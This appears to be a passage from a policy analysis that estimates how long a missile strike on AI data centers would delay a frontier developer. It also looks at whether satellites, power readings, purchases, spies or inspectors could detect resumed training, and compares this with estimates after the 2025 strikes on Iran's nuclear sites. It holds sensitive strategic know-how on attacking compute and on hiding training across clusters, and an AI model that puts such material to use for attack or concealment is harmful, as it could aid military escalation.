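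Leading developers use only a modest share of the compute in their own country. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller AI companies and ordinary cloud customers, among others.

By a rough calculation, pooling the surviving American compute would restore a leading developer's research to its old level almost at once, even after a strike that destroyed 89 percent of the national total. If the developer uses 12 percent of the world's compute and the US has 75 percent, the developer uses 16 percent of the American total, assuming all its chips are in the country. The strike model assumes that 37 percent of the developer's compute initially serves customers, which would leave about 10 percent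 of the national total for research and training. Nine-tenths of the 11 percent that survives the strike, if given to the developer's research, would also be about 10 percent. Later deliveries would then increase its research compute faster than before the strike.

In practice, the pooled chips would be less useful than the same number in one place. They would be of several types and scattered among many buildings, which is a serious problem for a large training run but less so for small experiments and for running AI researchers. The government would also need legal powers and time to use them, and banks, hospitals and the public would lose services they rely on. But the government would have few owners to deal with. Epoch AI found that five large companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2025.

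Pooling may also become less effective as the leading developers grow. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. A government could then take only a much smaller share of the world's compute from everyone else.

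The setback also depends on what the government would have done without the strike. If it was about to pool the country's compute anyway because it feared losing the race, then pooling belongs in both forecasts and can't offset the damage, so the setback would be close to the figure without pooling. An analyst who assumed the strike caused the pooling would underestimate the delay.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

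The model assumes that the defender keeps building at full pace. Its author acknowledges that missile strikes would frighten off investors and insurers, and says the results apply to a government that pays whatever is needed to stay on schedule. This would be expensive. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, and this spending already consumed most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. If private funding stopped and the government replaced only part of it, the delay would be longer than the model estimates.

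Losing buildings could cause the same error. If the owner planned to put new chips in halls that the strike destroyed, the chips may sit in a warehouse until the halls are rebuilt, and compute would then grow more slowly than in the model.

A government could also shorten the delay by speeding up deliveries, but chip manufacturing limits how far it could do this. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that company leaders consistently name manufacturing as the main bottleneck in the build-out. A rich country could still outbid foreign customers for existing output, which would speed its recovery at their expense.

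The forecast of algorithmic progress is probably the least certain input. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI increasingly takes over AI research, which speeds up its own improvement. If this happens more slowly than expected, a developer struck shortly before its goal needs longer to make up for the missing hardware, and the limit of three years is too low. A single strike long before the goal would instead cause a shorter delay than estimated, because reaching the goal later leaves more time for the lost chips to become unimportant.

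The time lost also depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute. If researchers can find better methods with few experiments, a strike delays them less than the model implies. If nearly every advance needs large experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it could delay them more. DeepSeek's success with limited hardware suggests the shorter delay, but DeepSeek was able to learn from the published work of better-equipped companies.

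The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* offers a rule of thumb that can serve as a loose check: a tenfold advantage in compute equals a lead of one to two years. By that rule, a developer that permanently had a tenth of its planned compute would be one to two years late. This is well below the 40 months in the worked example but within the model's range. The rule implies that the compute behind leading models grows between about threefold and tenfold a year, faster than the world's total.

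The model also counts only lost compute. A real attack might kill staff, cut the power to surviving sites or destroy the only copy of some data, any of which would lengthen the delay, though surviving checkpoints and finished models would keep the delay from becoming much longer. But the attack might also destroy less compute than the attacker believes, because chips in a ruined building can still work. An analyst who entered 90 percent when the true loss was 60 percent would overestimate the setback.

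Finally, a national percentage does not show whose compute was lost. A strike that destroys 20 percent of a country's compute might destroy nearly all of the leading developer's. Unless companies pooled their remaining compute, that developer would lose much more time than a 20 percent loss implies. If the strike mostly hit companies that were not trying to build frontier models, the leading developer might lose no time at all.

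Most of these errors would make the delay longer than the model estimates. The exceptions are faster deliveries, research that needs less compute, and overestimated damage. But the errors aren't equally likely, and several depend on how the defending government reacts. The range of one to five years seems reasonable for a very large attack on a country that continues developing AI as before. It doesn't apply to the loss of one or two data centers.

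### Comparing the delay with the lead

How much a six-month delay matters depends on how fast AI is improving. At METR's latest rate, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, models six months apart differ by a factor of 3.2 in the length of the tasks they can do. A developer six months behind a model that handles 27-hour tasks would have one that handles eight- or nine-hour tasks. At the older rate, with time horizons doubling every seven months, the factor would have been 1.8. A full year's delay now corresponds to a factor of about 10, compared with 3.3 at the older rate.

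The effect of a strike also depends on how far behind the rivals are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. The best American model with downloadable weights, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from an estimated 12–14 months to about two or three.

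A six-month setback to American developers would have left the US well ahead under the older estimate. Under the newer one, it would put China three or four months ahead if China lost no time. The gap also varies by subject. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind closed models in October 2026, so the same setback would bring open and closed models roughly level. These figures cover only public models, and the leading developers have stronger unreleased ones, so the real lead may be longer.

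Downloadable models also limit some setbacks. If a strike stopped all of a developer's work, the developer could still download a model about as good as the best public ones of three months earlier, and later versions as they came out. It would still need chips to run the model for many users or to improve on it. It would also depend on a foreign company continuing to publish model weights, which a war might end.

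US and Chinese models are apparently only months apart, which is hard to reconcile with the rule of thumb in Astral Codex Ten. The post puts US compute at ten times China's, which by its rule should mean a lead of one to two years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* likewise estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center.

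A country in second place that lost most of its compute might fall behind by less than a simple calculation suggests, probably because followers can learn from the leader's published research, downloadable weights or model outputs. A leader that lost the same share would have nobody to learn from until its rivals caught up. Any rivals that had been relying on its discoveries would also slow down.

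An attack can slow the attacker more directly. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI chips are made in East Asia, and a conflict that interrupted production there would leave both sides short. According to the strike model, China depends so heavily on imported and smuggled Nvidia chips that attacking American chip supplies would severely damage its own build-out. The American lead would then shrink only by the difference between the two countries' setbacks.

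A lead measured in months also grows when both countries slow down. If a chip shortage halves the pace of progress in both, China needs six months to close a gap it could have closed in three. The American lead has doubled in calendar time, even though the difference between the two countries' models is the same.

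## Whether an outsider could see training resume

Any estimate of a setback is a forecast, so an attacker will want to check it against what the developer does next. The most useful fact would be the date training resumes. Outsiders can follow the rebuilding of a large data center fairly well, but they have a much harder time telling what a working data center is computing or learning that training has moved to a different one.

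### Pictures of the site

Large AI data centers are hard to hide because their chips give off so much heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points to the massive chillers needed to keep the equipment from overheating. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds rows of backup generators and a substation as the other features that distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Analysts identify the cooling units in satellite images, count them, and calculate:

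power for computing = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers. Analysts can then use the power and the likely type of chip to estimate how many chips the site holds. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time, so if it estimates 100 megawatts, the true figure would usually be between 71 and 140.

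Estimating a site's capacity from its cooling equipment is accurate enough to follow a rebuild, and comparing the site with its own past may be more accurate still. If the owner has replaced 40 of 100 identical cooling units, the site can handle roughly 40 percent of its old load, whatever the exact capacity of each unit. But the analyst has to know what kind of units they are. Epoch AI once used its cooling-tower formula on a Microsoft site that had different equipment and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the size of the building. Some Amazon buildings can also hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside to count.

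The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that ordinary satellite images work better for tracking construction than day-to-day operation, because a completed data center changes little on the outside. Parked cars show only that staff are probably there, and analysts can count cooling towers but can't tell how fast the fans are turning. After a strike, images could therefore give the earliest date the site might work again, but they couldn't confirm that anyone was training a model there.

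### Heat and electricity

Thermal images come closer to showing activity. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to help tell when a data center has started operating. A foreign government would usually have to rely on satellites, which are improving. The company SatVu launched one in March 2026 that can resolve details as small as 3.5 meters, enough to show the heat of individual buildings. But the Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal images of working data centers as a subject for future research, so there is little public evidence of how well thermal imaging would work.

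Electricity use is another sign. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and cites an estimate that only about 500 data centers in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes on enforcement, notes that the power lines to facilities of this size are visible even in public satellite images. It says that probably no large data center currently runs on buried lines.

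A fixed power threshold would soon become outdated, though. Each year, chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the year before, so after three years a site drawing 32 megawatts could do the work that once took 130. A government might also be able to generate power secretly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

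Even a perfect measurement of total power would show only that the chips were busy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that the pattern of power use might distinguish developing a model from running a finished one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives this some support, describing training loads as fairly predictable and inference and research loads as much more variable. But seeing the pattern takes frequent measurements, probably from a meter. A satellite passing overhead occasionally would get only a few snapshots, in which a busy training cluster and a busy chatbot service could look the same.

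### Purchases, people and messages

A developer that has lost its chips may have to buy more, and the sellers keep records. The draft treaty would have inspectors collect several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors and check samples of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would also use information from the suppliers of a data center's other specialized parts. A state whose companies sell these products might be able to inspect their records without any agreement.

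Chip orders are hard to interpret because the large developers were already buying chips very quickly. Suppose a developer plans to buy 300,000 chips this year, loses 100,000 in a strike, and then receives 320,000. The extra 20,000 may be replacements, or the company may have expanded its plans. The delivery also doesn't show when training resumes, since the chips could sit in a warehouse for months. A developer that moves its work to chips it already owns doesn't need to order any.

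Official records also miss smuggled chips. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US needs something like a Know Your Customer scheme, in which sellers must identify their buyers, to learn how others are getting around its export controls.

Someone inside the company could know whether training has resumed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international authorities, and rates such methods as highly feasible within a year. An intercepted message could reveal a restart just as directly.

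It is hard to know what information from inside a developer refers to and whether to believe it. A large developer has many training runs, so "the run is back up" might describe a small test. An employee at the ruined site may not know where the work went, and managers will probably tell fewer people after losing a data center. They may also feed false information to anyone they suspect of leaking. A single good source could still be more useful than hundreds of photographs, but the attacking government might be unable to show its evidence to allies without exposing that source.

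### Watching the wrong building

In the earlier example of a developer with two equal clusters, the struck site was out of use for a year, but training resumed elsewhere after six weeks. Anyone watching only the ruins would have seen no recovery while the run restarted and finished. An observer could also wrongly conclude that training had resumed, because the owner might rebuild the site and fill it with chips but use them all to serve customers, leaving the interrupted run abandoned.

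A cluster that takes over a training run may look the same as before, because it was probably already busy and its heat and power use would hardly change. Epoch AI often can't tell who uses a data center or how much of it they use, because the rental deals are secret. It also estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute as of 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the known gaps are at smaller sites, though a frontier run would more likely move to a large one, and intelligence agencies presumably have better coverage. But even a complete map of the world's data centers would not show which of them had taken over the run.

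Training has also become harder to tell apart from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, most of the chips run the model's attempts at tasks. This is inference, the same kind of computing used to answer customers' requests. In one run across more than 800 machines or groups of machines, Prime Intellect used four times as much compute for these attempts as for updating the model, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). An observer who found a cluster doing mostly inference therefore could not rule out training.

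The developer's public products might give a better clue. If the developer took chips away from customers to continue an important training run, its service might slow down or it might limit each customer's usage. But losing the site could have the same effects even if all training had stopped.

### Training spread over several sites

A developer might also continue the run on several clusters at once. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centers from volunteers who pool computers over the internet. The companies are much closer to the frontier, though they still prefer to keep chips close together. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) say in *Inside Prometheus* that the first phase of a gigawatt-scale cluster made Meta's recent Muse models possible. Even that cluster occupies more than one site, according to Epoch AI.

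The report on Gemini described how Google trained models synchronously across data centers. Lockwood's *multicluster training* collects similar statements from Microsoft, including one in which Mark Russinovich, a senior engineer, calls training across data centers "inevitable" at the scale models are reaching. Nvidia has tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

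Epoch AI designed a much larger hypothetical training run, which would use 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern US, connected by a 4,800-kilometer loop of fiber. Each site would process part of every batch of data, then exchange results with the others before the next batch. Processing a batch would take about five seconds and the exchange less than a quarter of a second, so the run would take at most 5 percent longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

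These penalties are small only if the developer has already built the network. Each link would carry 30 times as much data as a major transatlantic cable, and a company that started laying the fiber after a strike would need permits across several states. Distance can also slow training more than Epoch AI's design implies. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) simulates two data centers up to 1,000 kilometers apart and warns that the delay over tens to hundreds of kilometers can significantly reduce the share of time that chips spend on useful work. The paper is by researchers at Corning, a fiber manufacturer, and compares ordinary fiber with a faster kind, so the company has a commercial interest in the problem.

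Google DeepMind's method avoids most of this traffic by exchanging updates only occasionally. Douillard reports that in a simulation with eight data centers, it needed 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198. The resulting models averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for standard training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also describes a simulation of failures among 1.2 million chips. Chips divided into eight groups spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent in a conventional system that could drop its failed parts.

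The same method lets a developer mix two generations of chips and borrow spare ones. For a model with 2 billion parameters, adding borrowed chips for part of the run cut training time by up to 38 percent, while the conventional method saved at most 20 percent. This might be very useful to a developer that had lost its main cluster, since it could use whatever chips were free at its other sites, and no single site would then show a large change. But the paper's comparisons stop at 9 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have.

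How much efficiency a developer would lose by splitting a training run is uncertain. Epoch AI cites an earlier study in which splitting a run into eight groups had the same effect as cutting its compute by a factor of 1.5. It extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a central site. DeepMind's newer version of the method roughly matched standard training with eight groups, so the penalty at that scale may now be smaller. Nobody has published a test of the estimate for 10,000 groups.

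At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the public internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the frontier, and would take five and a half years to catch up if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that these projects could find enough chips. *Agora* (2026) describes a more recent run that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on scattered GPUs. The developers call the loss of efficiency modest, but the run slowed sharply twice when participants dropped out. A frontier developer recovering from a strike would therefore probably use its own data centers, and analysts would have dozens of sites to consider instead of millions of home computers.

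### What it means to see nothing

In most weeks after a strike, analysts would probably see no sign of training anywhere. Suppose they start out thinking there is an even chance that it has resumed. If it has, there is a 60 percent chance that they see no sign. If it hasn't, there is a 95 percent chance that they see no sign, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. When they see nothing, the probability that training has resumed becomes

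(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.30 ÷ 0.775, or about 39 percent.

Silence has only lowered the probability from 50 to 39 percent, because silence was likely either way. A positive sign would have raised it to 89 percent. The starting belief matters a great deal too:

| Probability before looking | After seeing no sign | After seeing a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 67% |
| 50% | 39% | 89% |
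| 80% | 72% | 97% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why analysts should learn about a developer's other clusters before they decide what it means to see no sign of training. If they know that the developer had a suitable spare cluster and a recent checkpoint, they might start with an 80 percent probability that training resumed, and seeing no sign of it would still leave resumption much more likely than not.

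Several months without signs of training would not settle whether it had resumed, because analysts who miss the training in one month will often miss it in the next for the same reason. If each month were an independent test, three quiet months would bring the even odds down to 20 percent. But suppose that 50 of the 60 percentage points in the chance of a miss come from the possibility that the work has moved somewhere nobody is watching. Even if analysts missed nothing at the watched sites, a lack of signs would then still leave a probability of about 34 percent that training had resumed.

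### Late models and official statements

The developer may eventually release a model, which would prove that its training was finished. The strike is an obvious explanation for a late release, but the run may have gone badly for other reasons. The developer may also have finished training on time and then lacked the chips to serve millions of users, or the government may have kept the model secret for its own use. In both cases, public release would be set back much longer than the capability.

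An on-time release can be just as misleading. Suppose a model finished training two weeks before the strike and needed two months of testing, which staff could do at another site. It would come out on schedule, about six weeks after the strike, and the damage would first show up in the next model's release date. The developer could also give the planned name to a smaller model. Outsiders can test a public model's abilities, but if it is as good as they expected, they still won't know whether the developer kept its compute or found better methods.

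The developer's own statements are no more reliable. The developer may want the attacker to overestimate or underestimate the damage. It also has reason to describe the damage as disastrous if it wants emergency money or priority for chips, and to promise a quick recovery if it wants to keep its customers and investors.

Owners make doubtful claims even in peacetime. In April 2025, the builder of a large data center in the UAE announced that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with a satellite image taken 18 days earlier, which showed unfinished foundations. Judging by later images, the steel was only nearing completion around August, although the builder may have meant something else by "steel structures."

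Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Amazon had little to gain from telling its Gulf customers that some of their data was permanently lost, so the admission was easy to believe. A private company would also have trouble telling an attacker that it was ruined while telling its investors that it was fine. A secret government project has no customers or investors to reassure, so it could more easily say whatever suited it.

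### Waiting, striking again or demanding inspection

An attacker that thinks there is a 39 percent chance that training has resumed could wait for better evidence. Waiting avoids a needless second attack, and it makes sense if the developer is still years from the goal the attacker fears. But an interrupted run may need only another 40 days on an equivalent cluster, so it could finish before the evidence arrives.

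Striking again is hard to justify at those odds. There is a 61 percent chance that training has not resumed, and if it has, the attacker has to know where. If five clusters are equally plausible sites, an attack on one would have only about an 8 percent chance of hitting the training. It would also certainly damage whatever else was running there and could widen the war.

The developer might also resume training gradually, starting with small tests, then using part of a cluster, and only later returning to full scale. MIRI calls this problem "salami slicing," in which a state advances by steps so small that none clearly justifies a response.

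The remaining option is to demand inspections. This was part of the original MAIM proposal, in which the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand transparency so that they don't have to rely on spying alone. Abecassis objects that this is circular. A threat to attack if a rival crosses a certain line only works if the attacker can see when that happens. If the attacker needs inspections to see it, it can't use the same threat to obtain them.

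Abecassis identifies one solution, which is to threaten something the attacker can already see, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. He says this appears to be unprecedented. States would have reason to resist such blackmail, and anything they disclosed because of it would need very close scrutiny. He prefers limiting hardware earlier, which would also be easier to monitor.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence is an "organic pathway" to cooperation. In their account, states begin with the espionage and sabotage they can already carry out. Governments won't rush to set up verification without a strong reason, and the danger of sabotage gives them one, since they would probably rather have visibility into each other's projects than compete without it. Inspections can then supplement the spying. Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that a threat needs a precise threshold. US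 generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

Detection this unreliable is more useful for deterrence than for damage assessment. In the example above, a developer that resumed training would have a 40 percent chance of being discovered, which might be enough to make it hesitate. But if the attacker starts with even odds and sees no sign of training, there is still a 39 percent chance that training has resumed. False alarms are a problem for both purposes. With the same starting odds, one sign in nine would be false, so a state that had obeyed the demand might be bombed anyway. The more likely that is, the less reason the state has to obey.

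After a strike, the attacker could also threaten to attack again if the rival refuses to admit inspectors. Everyone can see a refusal, so the attacker could act on this threat without first detecting training. But a refusal is weak evidence that training has resumed, because few governments would want to show their remaining data centers to a state that had just bombed one. International inspectors lost access to Iran's enrichment sites after the strikes of 2025, and an AI developer's government might also deny inspectors access after a strike.

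### What inspectors could establish

If the defender did agree, inspectors could learn several things that satellites can't show. They could enter the damaged halls and test which chips still work, then compare serial numbers with sales records to see how many the developer had in reserve. They could look for rooms missing from the plans, a check that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends for finding undeclared clusters. At the developer's other sites, they could read the job schedules and interview the staff to find out which chips each run was using.

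Inspectors could also learn the age of the last surviving checkpoint and the speed of the replacement cluster. Those two figures and the date work resumed are nearly all an analyst needs to calculate the setback to an interrupted run. The inspectors would still have to estimate when the run would have finished without the strike, but the developer's internal schedule would be a better guide than anything available from outside.

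A visit shows what the developer is doing on one day, and agreed monitoring could cover the time between visits. Meters at each large cluster could record power use continuously, which would make it more practical to tell training from inference. Hendrycks and Khoja propose chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections, and describe the work on both as promising but early.

The defender would worry that the inspectors' findings could help the attacker choose its next target. It might accept a neutral body that kept the details to itself and reported only whether a training run above an agreed size was under way. The attacker would get less information than from a full report, but still find out what it most wanted to know.

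Suppose such an arrangement raised the chance of detecting resumed training from 40 to 90 percent, with the same rate of false alarms. Starting from even odds, a report of no training would lower the probability that training had resumed to about 10 percent instead of 39. That figure assumes the inspectors know about nearly every cluster that could do the work, since they could be right about every declared site and still miss a run at an undeclared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that the growing success of training on many smaller clusters makes hidden ones harder to find.

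## How well setbacks to nuclear programs have been estimated

No attack is known to have interrupted a frontier AI project, so nobody can yet compare a predicted setback with a real one. But states have attacked nuclear programs several times, and their estimates of the resulting setbacks are the closest available record. In the best-documented recent case, the bombing of Iran in June 2025, US officials' estimates ranged from a few months to several years.

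To make a bomb from uranium, a country first has to enrich it, which means raising the share of the one form that can sustain an explosion. Iran did this with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed and are linked in groups called cascades. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. After enrichment, the country has to turn the gas into metal and build a working device around it.

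Iran had already done most of the enrichment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

### The first estimates

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the US struck Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence arm, wrote a first damage assessment within about a day. According to Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*, the DIA estimated with low confidence that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by less than six months, and it had not coordinated the assessment with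 the other intelligence agencies.

The DIA didn't publish this assessment, so the public knows it only through people who described it to reporters. *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran's nuclear program* (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025) reports that the DIA thought the bombs had collapsed the entrance to Fordo without destroying the halls below. The DIA also thought that most of Iran's centrifuges were intact and that Iran had moved some of its enriched uranium before the strikes.

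One source said Iran could restart in one to two months at the earliest, according to The Times of Israel's *American strikes only set Iran's nuclear program back by months*. Another said the timing would depend on how long Iran took to dig out the sites and restore their power and water. A US official who had read the assessment said it had many caveats and that a more refined version would follow.

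On 25 June, the CIA gave a much more favorable account. Its *Statement from Director John Ratcliffe about Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) cites new intelligence, from a source or method that had been reliable in the past, that the strikes had destroyed several key facilities and that Iran would need years to rebuild them. A week later, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the strikes had set the program back by one to two years, "probably closer to two." According to Al-Monitor's *Pentagon*, this was the first figure anyone in the administration had given publicly.

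Israeli estimates were longer still. A military spokesman said Iran would need more than two years to rebuild, according to JNS's *Israel believes Iranian nuclear program was set back by years*. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said the strikes had set back Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons by "many years" (Jewish Insider, 2025). But IAEA director Rafael Grossi told CBS News that Iran could have a few cascades enriching uranium within months.

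Some of this disagreement was about facts, such as how many centrifuges had survived. The DIA reportedly thought most had, while Grossi said those at Fordo no longer worked because centrifuges are delicate and the vibration from the bombs would have wrecked them. Later evidence favors Grossi. By September 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported that the attacks had destroyed or disabled the vast majority of Iran's roughly 20,000 centrifuges, though a significant number had survived deep underground.

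### Rebuilding a plant or building a bomb

The estimates also described different goals:

| Estimate | Delay | What would take that long |
|---|---|---|
| DIA, June 2025 | Less than six months | Getting the program running again |
| CIA, June 2025 | Years | Rebuilding several key facilities |
| Israeli military, June 2025 | More than two years | Rebuilding the program |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | One to two years | Unclear |

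The Pentagon's figure is hard to classify. Al-Monitor applies it to the enrichment program, but Parnell also said that Iran was much further from a nuclear weapon.

The CIA and the DIA could both have been right because, as Just Security points out, Iran doesn't need to rebuild all three sites to make a weapon. It might use a small secret plant instead. Similarly, an AI developer might finish a training run on its second cluster before it has rebuilt the first.

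US intelligence also estimated how long Iran would need to build a bomb if its leaders decided to. The estimate was about three to six months before the strikes and about nine months to a year afterwards, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Both ends of the range rose by six months, which implies that the strikes delayed a first bomb by about half a year. That is close to the DIA's first figure and much shorter than the Pentagon's.

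The match suggests that public claims of a setback of several years overstated the delay to a bomb, even if they were correct about the buildings. It doesn't prove that the DIA's reasoning was sound, because its analysts seem to have been too pessimistic about the surviving centrifuges, and the two figures measure slightly different things.

Much depended on whether Iran could still get to its uranium. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, works through two cases. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* estimates only the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one weapon, and assumes that Iran has thousands of centrifuges stored elsewhere:

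- **Iran can use its whole stock.** Installing nine cascades of advanced centrifuges takes about six weeks, and enriching enough 60 percent uranium for one weapon takes another 5 to 10 days. CSIS gives a total of roughly one to three months.
- **Iran has lost its 20 and 60 percent uranium.** It has to start again from uranium enriched to 5 percent or less, which takes 15 to 20 cascades in three stages. CSIS gives a total of at least 6 to 12 months.

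The second total could be much longer. CSIS allows six months to a year for restoring the capacity to enrich, 10 to 12 weeks for setting up cascades, and one or two months for the enrichment itself. If none of these steps overlapped, they would take about 9 to 17 months.

Israeli officials believed the uranium was still under the rubble at Isfahan and Fordo, while some US and IAEA officials suggested that Iran still had access to it. This disagreement alone could explain much of the gap between their estimates. CSIS also suggests that the two governments had different expectations of how Iran would recover. The Israelis reportedly assumed it would abandon the bombed sites and build new ones, while the Americans assumed it would repair them.

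US and Israeli estimates of how soon Iran could build a nuclear weapon referred to different kinds of weapon. Before the strikes, according to CSIS, US analysts thought Iran would need at least three months to assemble a weapon it could deliver, while Israel's Mossad thought it could make a crude device in 15 days. Destroying the equipment for fitting a warhead to a missile would delay a deliverable weapon but might not delay a crude device.

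According to Price and colleagues, Vice President JD Vance said that even if Iran kept all of its uranium enriched to 60 percent, the mission had succeeded as long as Iran could not enrich it further or turn it into a weapon. This is a reasonable short-term definition of success, but it leaves out how long Iran would remain unable to do those things.

All the estimates of time to a bomb start from the day Iran's leaders decide to build one. Before the strikes, US intelligence thought they had not made that decision. Without the strikes, Iran might never have built a bomb, in which case the strikes could not have delayed one and might even have brought one forward. A six-month technical delay would matter little if the war also persuaded Iran to start. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* cites a New York Times report that US agencies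 think the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, wants a bomb more than his father did.

### Political pressure

President Trump declared the sites "completely and fully obliterated" before anyone had assessed them properly, which made any lower estimate politically awkward. The DIA doubted how badly the strike had damaged halls deep under a mountain, which the bombs might not have reached. Trump's press secretary called the DIA assessment "flat-out wrong" and argued that everyone knows what fourteen 30,000-pound bombs do when they land perfectly on their targets. But landing on target does not show that the bombs reached the halls.

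The White House also published *Experts Agree* (2025), a collection of favorable statements introduced with the claim that every knowledgeable person agreed. It quotes Grossi on the ruined centrifuges. His statement covered only the centrifuges, and a few days later he said that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

The administration said it would limit the intelligence it gave Congress, and the FBI began investigating the leak. Senators received a classified briefing on 26 June, but it evidently did not settle how long the delay would be. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said afterward that it still appeared to be "a handful of months," while the administration continued to speak of years.

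In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Military Times' *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency* (2025) reports that the Pentagon gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the Iran assessment was the cause. Critics feared that analysts would hesitate to reach conclusions the president disliked.

This makes the later US estimates hard to interpret. Later assessments usually deserve more weight because analysts have had time to collect evidence, and the first DIA report was rushed. But political pressure also increased after the leak. The longer estimates that followed could reflect better evidence, greater pressure, or both, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

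Analysts seem to have kept their independence. The estimate of nine months to a year was much less favorable than the official line. In March 2026, during a new war that Trump justified partly by the nuclear threat, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard told the Senate in writing that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capacity. SpaceWar reports that she omitted this from her spoken testimony and said she had not had enough time.

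Pressure can also make a program look healthier than it is. In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal and CNN reported that Israel had told the US that Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain, an unfinished site very deep underground near Natanz. US and Israeli defense sources had been telling The Jerusalem Post that the site posed no current threat. The Jerusalem Post later reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was hoping to persuade Trump to strike. It could not establish whether Israeli officials had exaggerated or Americans had exaggerated what they heard. A government may therefore prefer a long estimate of the setback when it is defending its last attack and a short estimate when it wants to attack again.

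### A year and a half later

The US and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the two sides agreed to a truce on 7 April. Sources told Reuters that in early May, US intelligence still thought Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb. They said American strikes had concentrated on conventional forces, although Israel had hit some nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant. Some analysts thought few major nuclear targets remained that could be destroyed easily and safely.

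Israel's later view was more favorable, but more cautious than its first statements. In early September, The Jerusalem Post reported that the attacks had set the program back by "some years" and that Iran had no centrifuges enriching uranium. However, the damage was less complete than senior Israeli officials had admitted after each round of fighting. Several sources worried that Iran could eventually make enough material for a bomb with a few hundred salvaged centrifuges and about a tenth of its more highly enriched uranium.

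The inspectors could not settle the question because Iran had kept them away from the bombed sites since June 2025. Iran's atomic energy chief said they could not return without an agreed protocol for wartime inspections (PressTV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). The US, Britain, France and Germany replied that there was no technical obstacle. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the IAEA's November board meeting were at Bushehr, an undamaged power plant.

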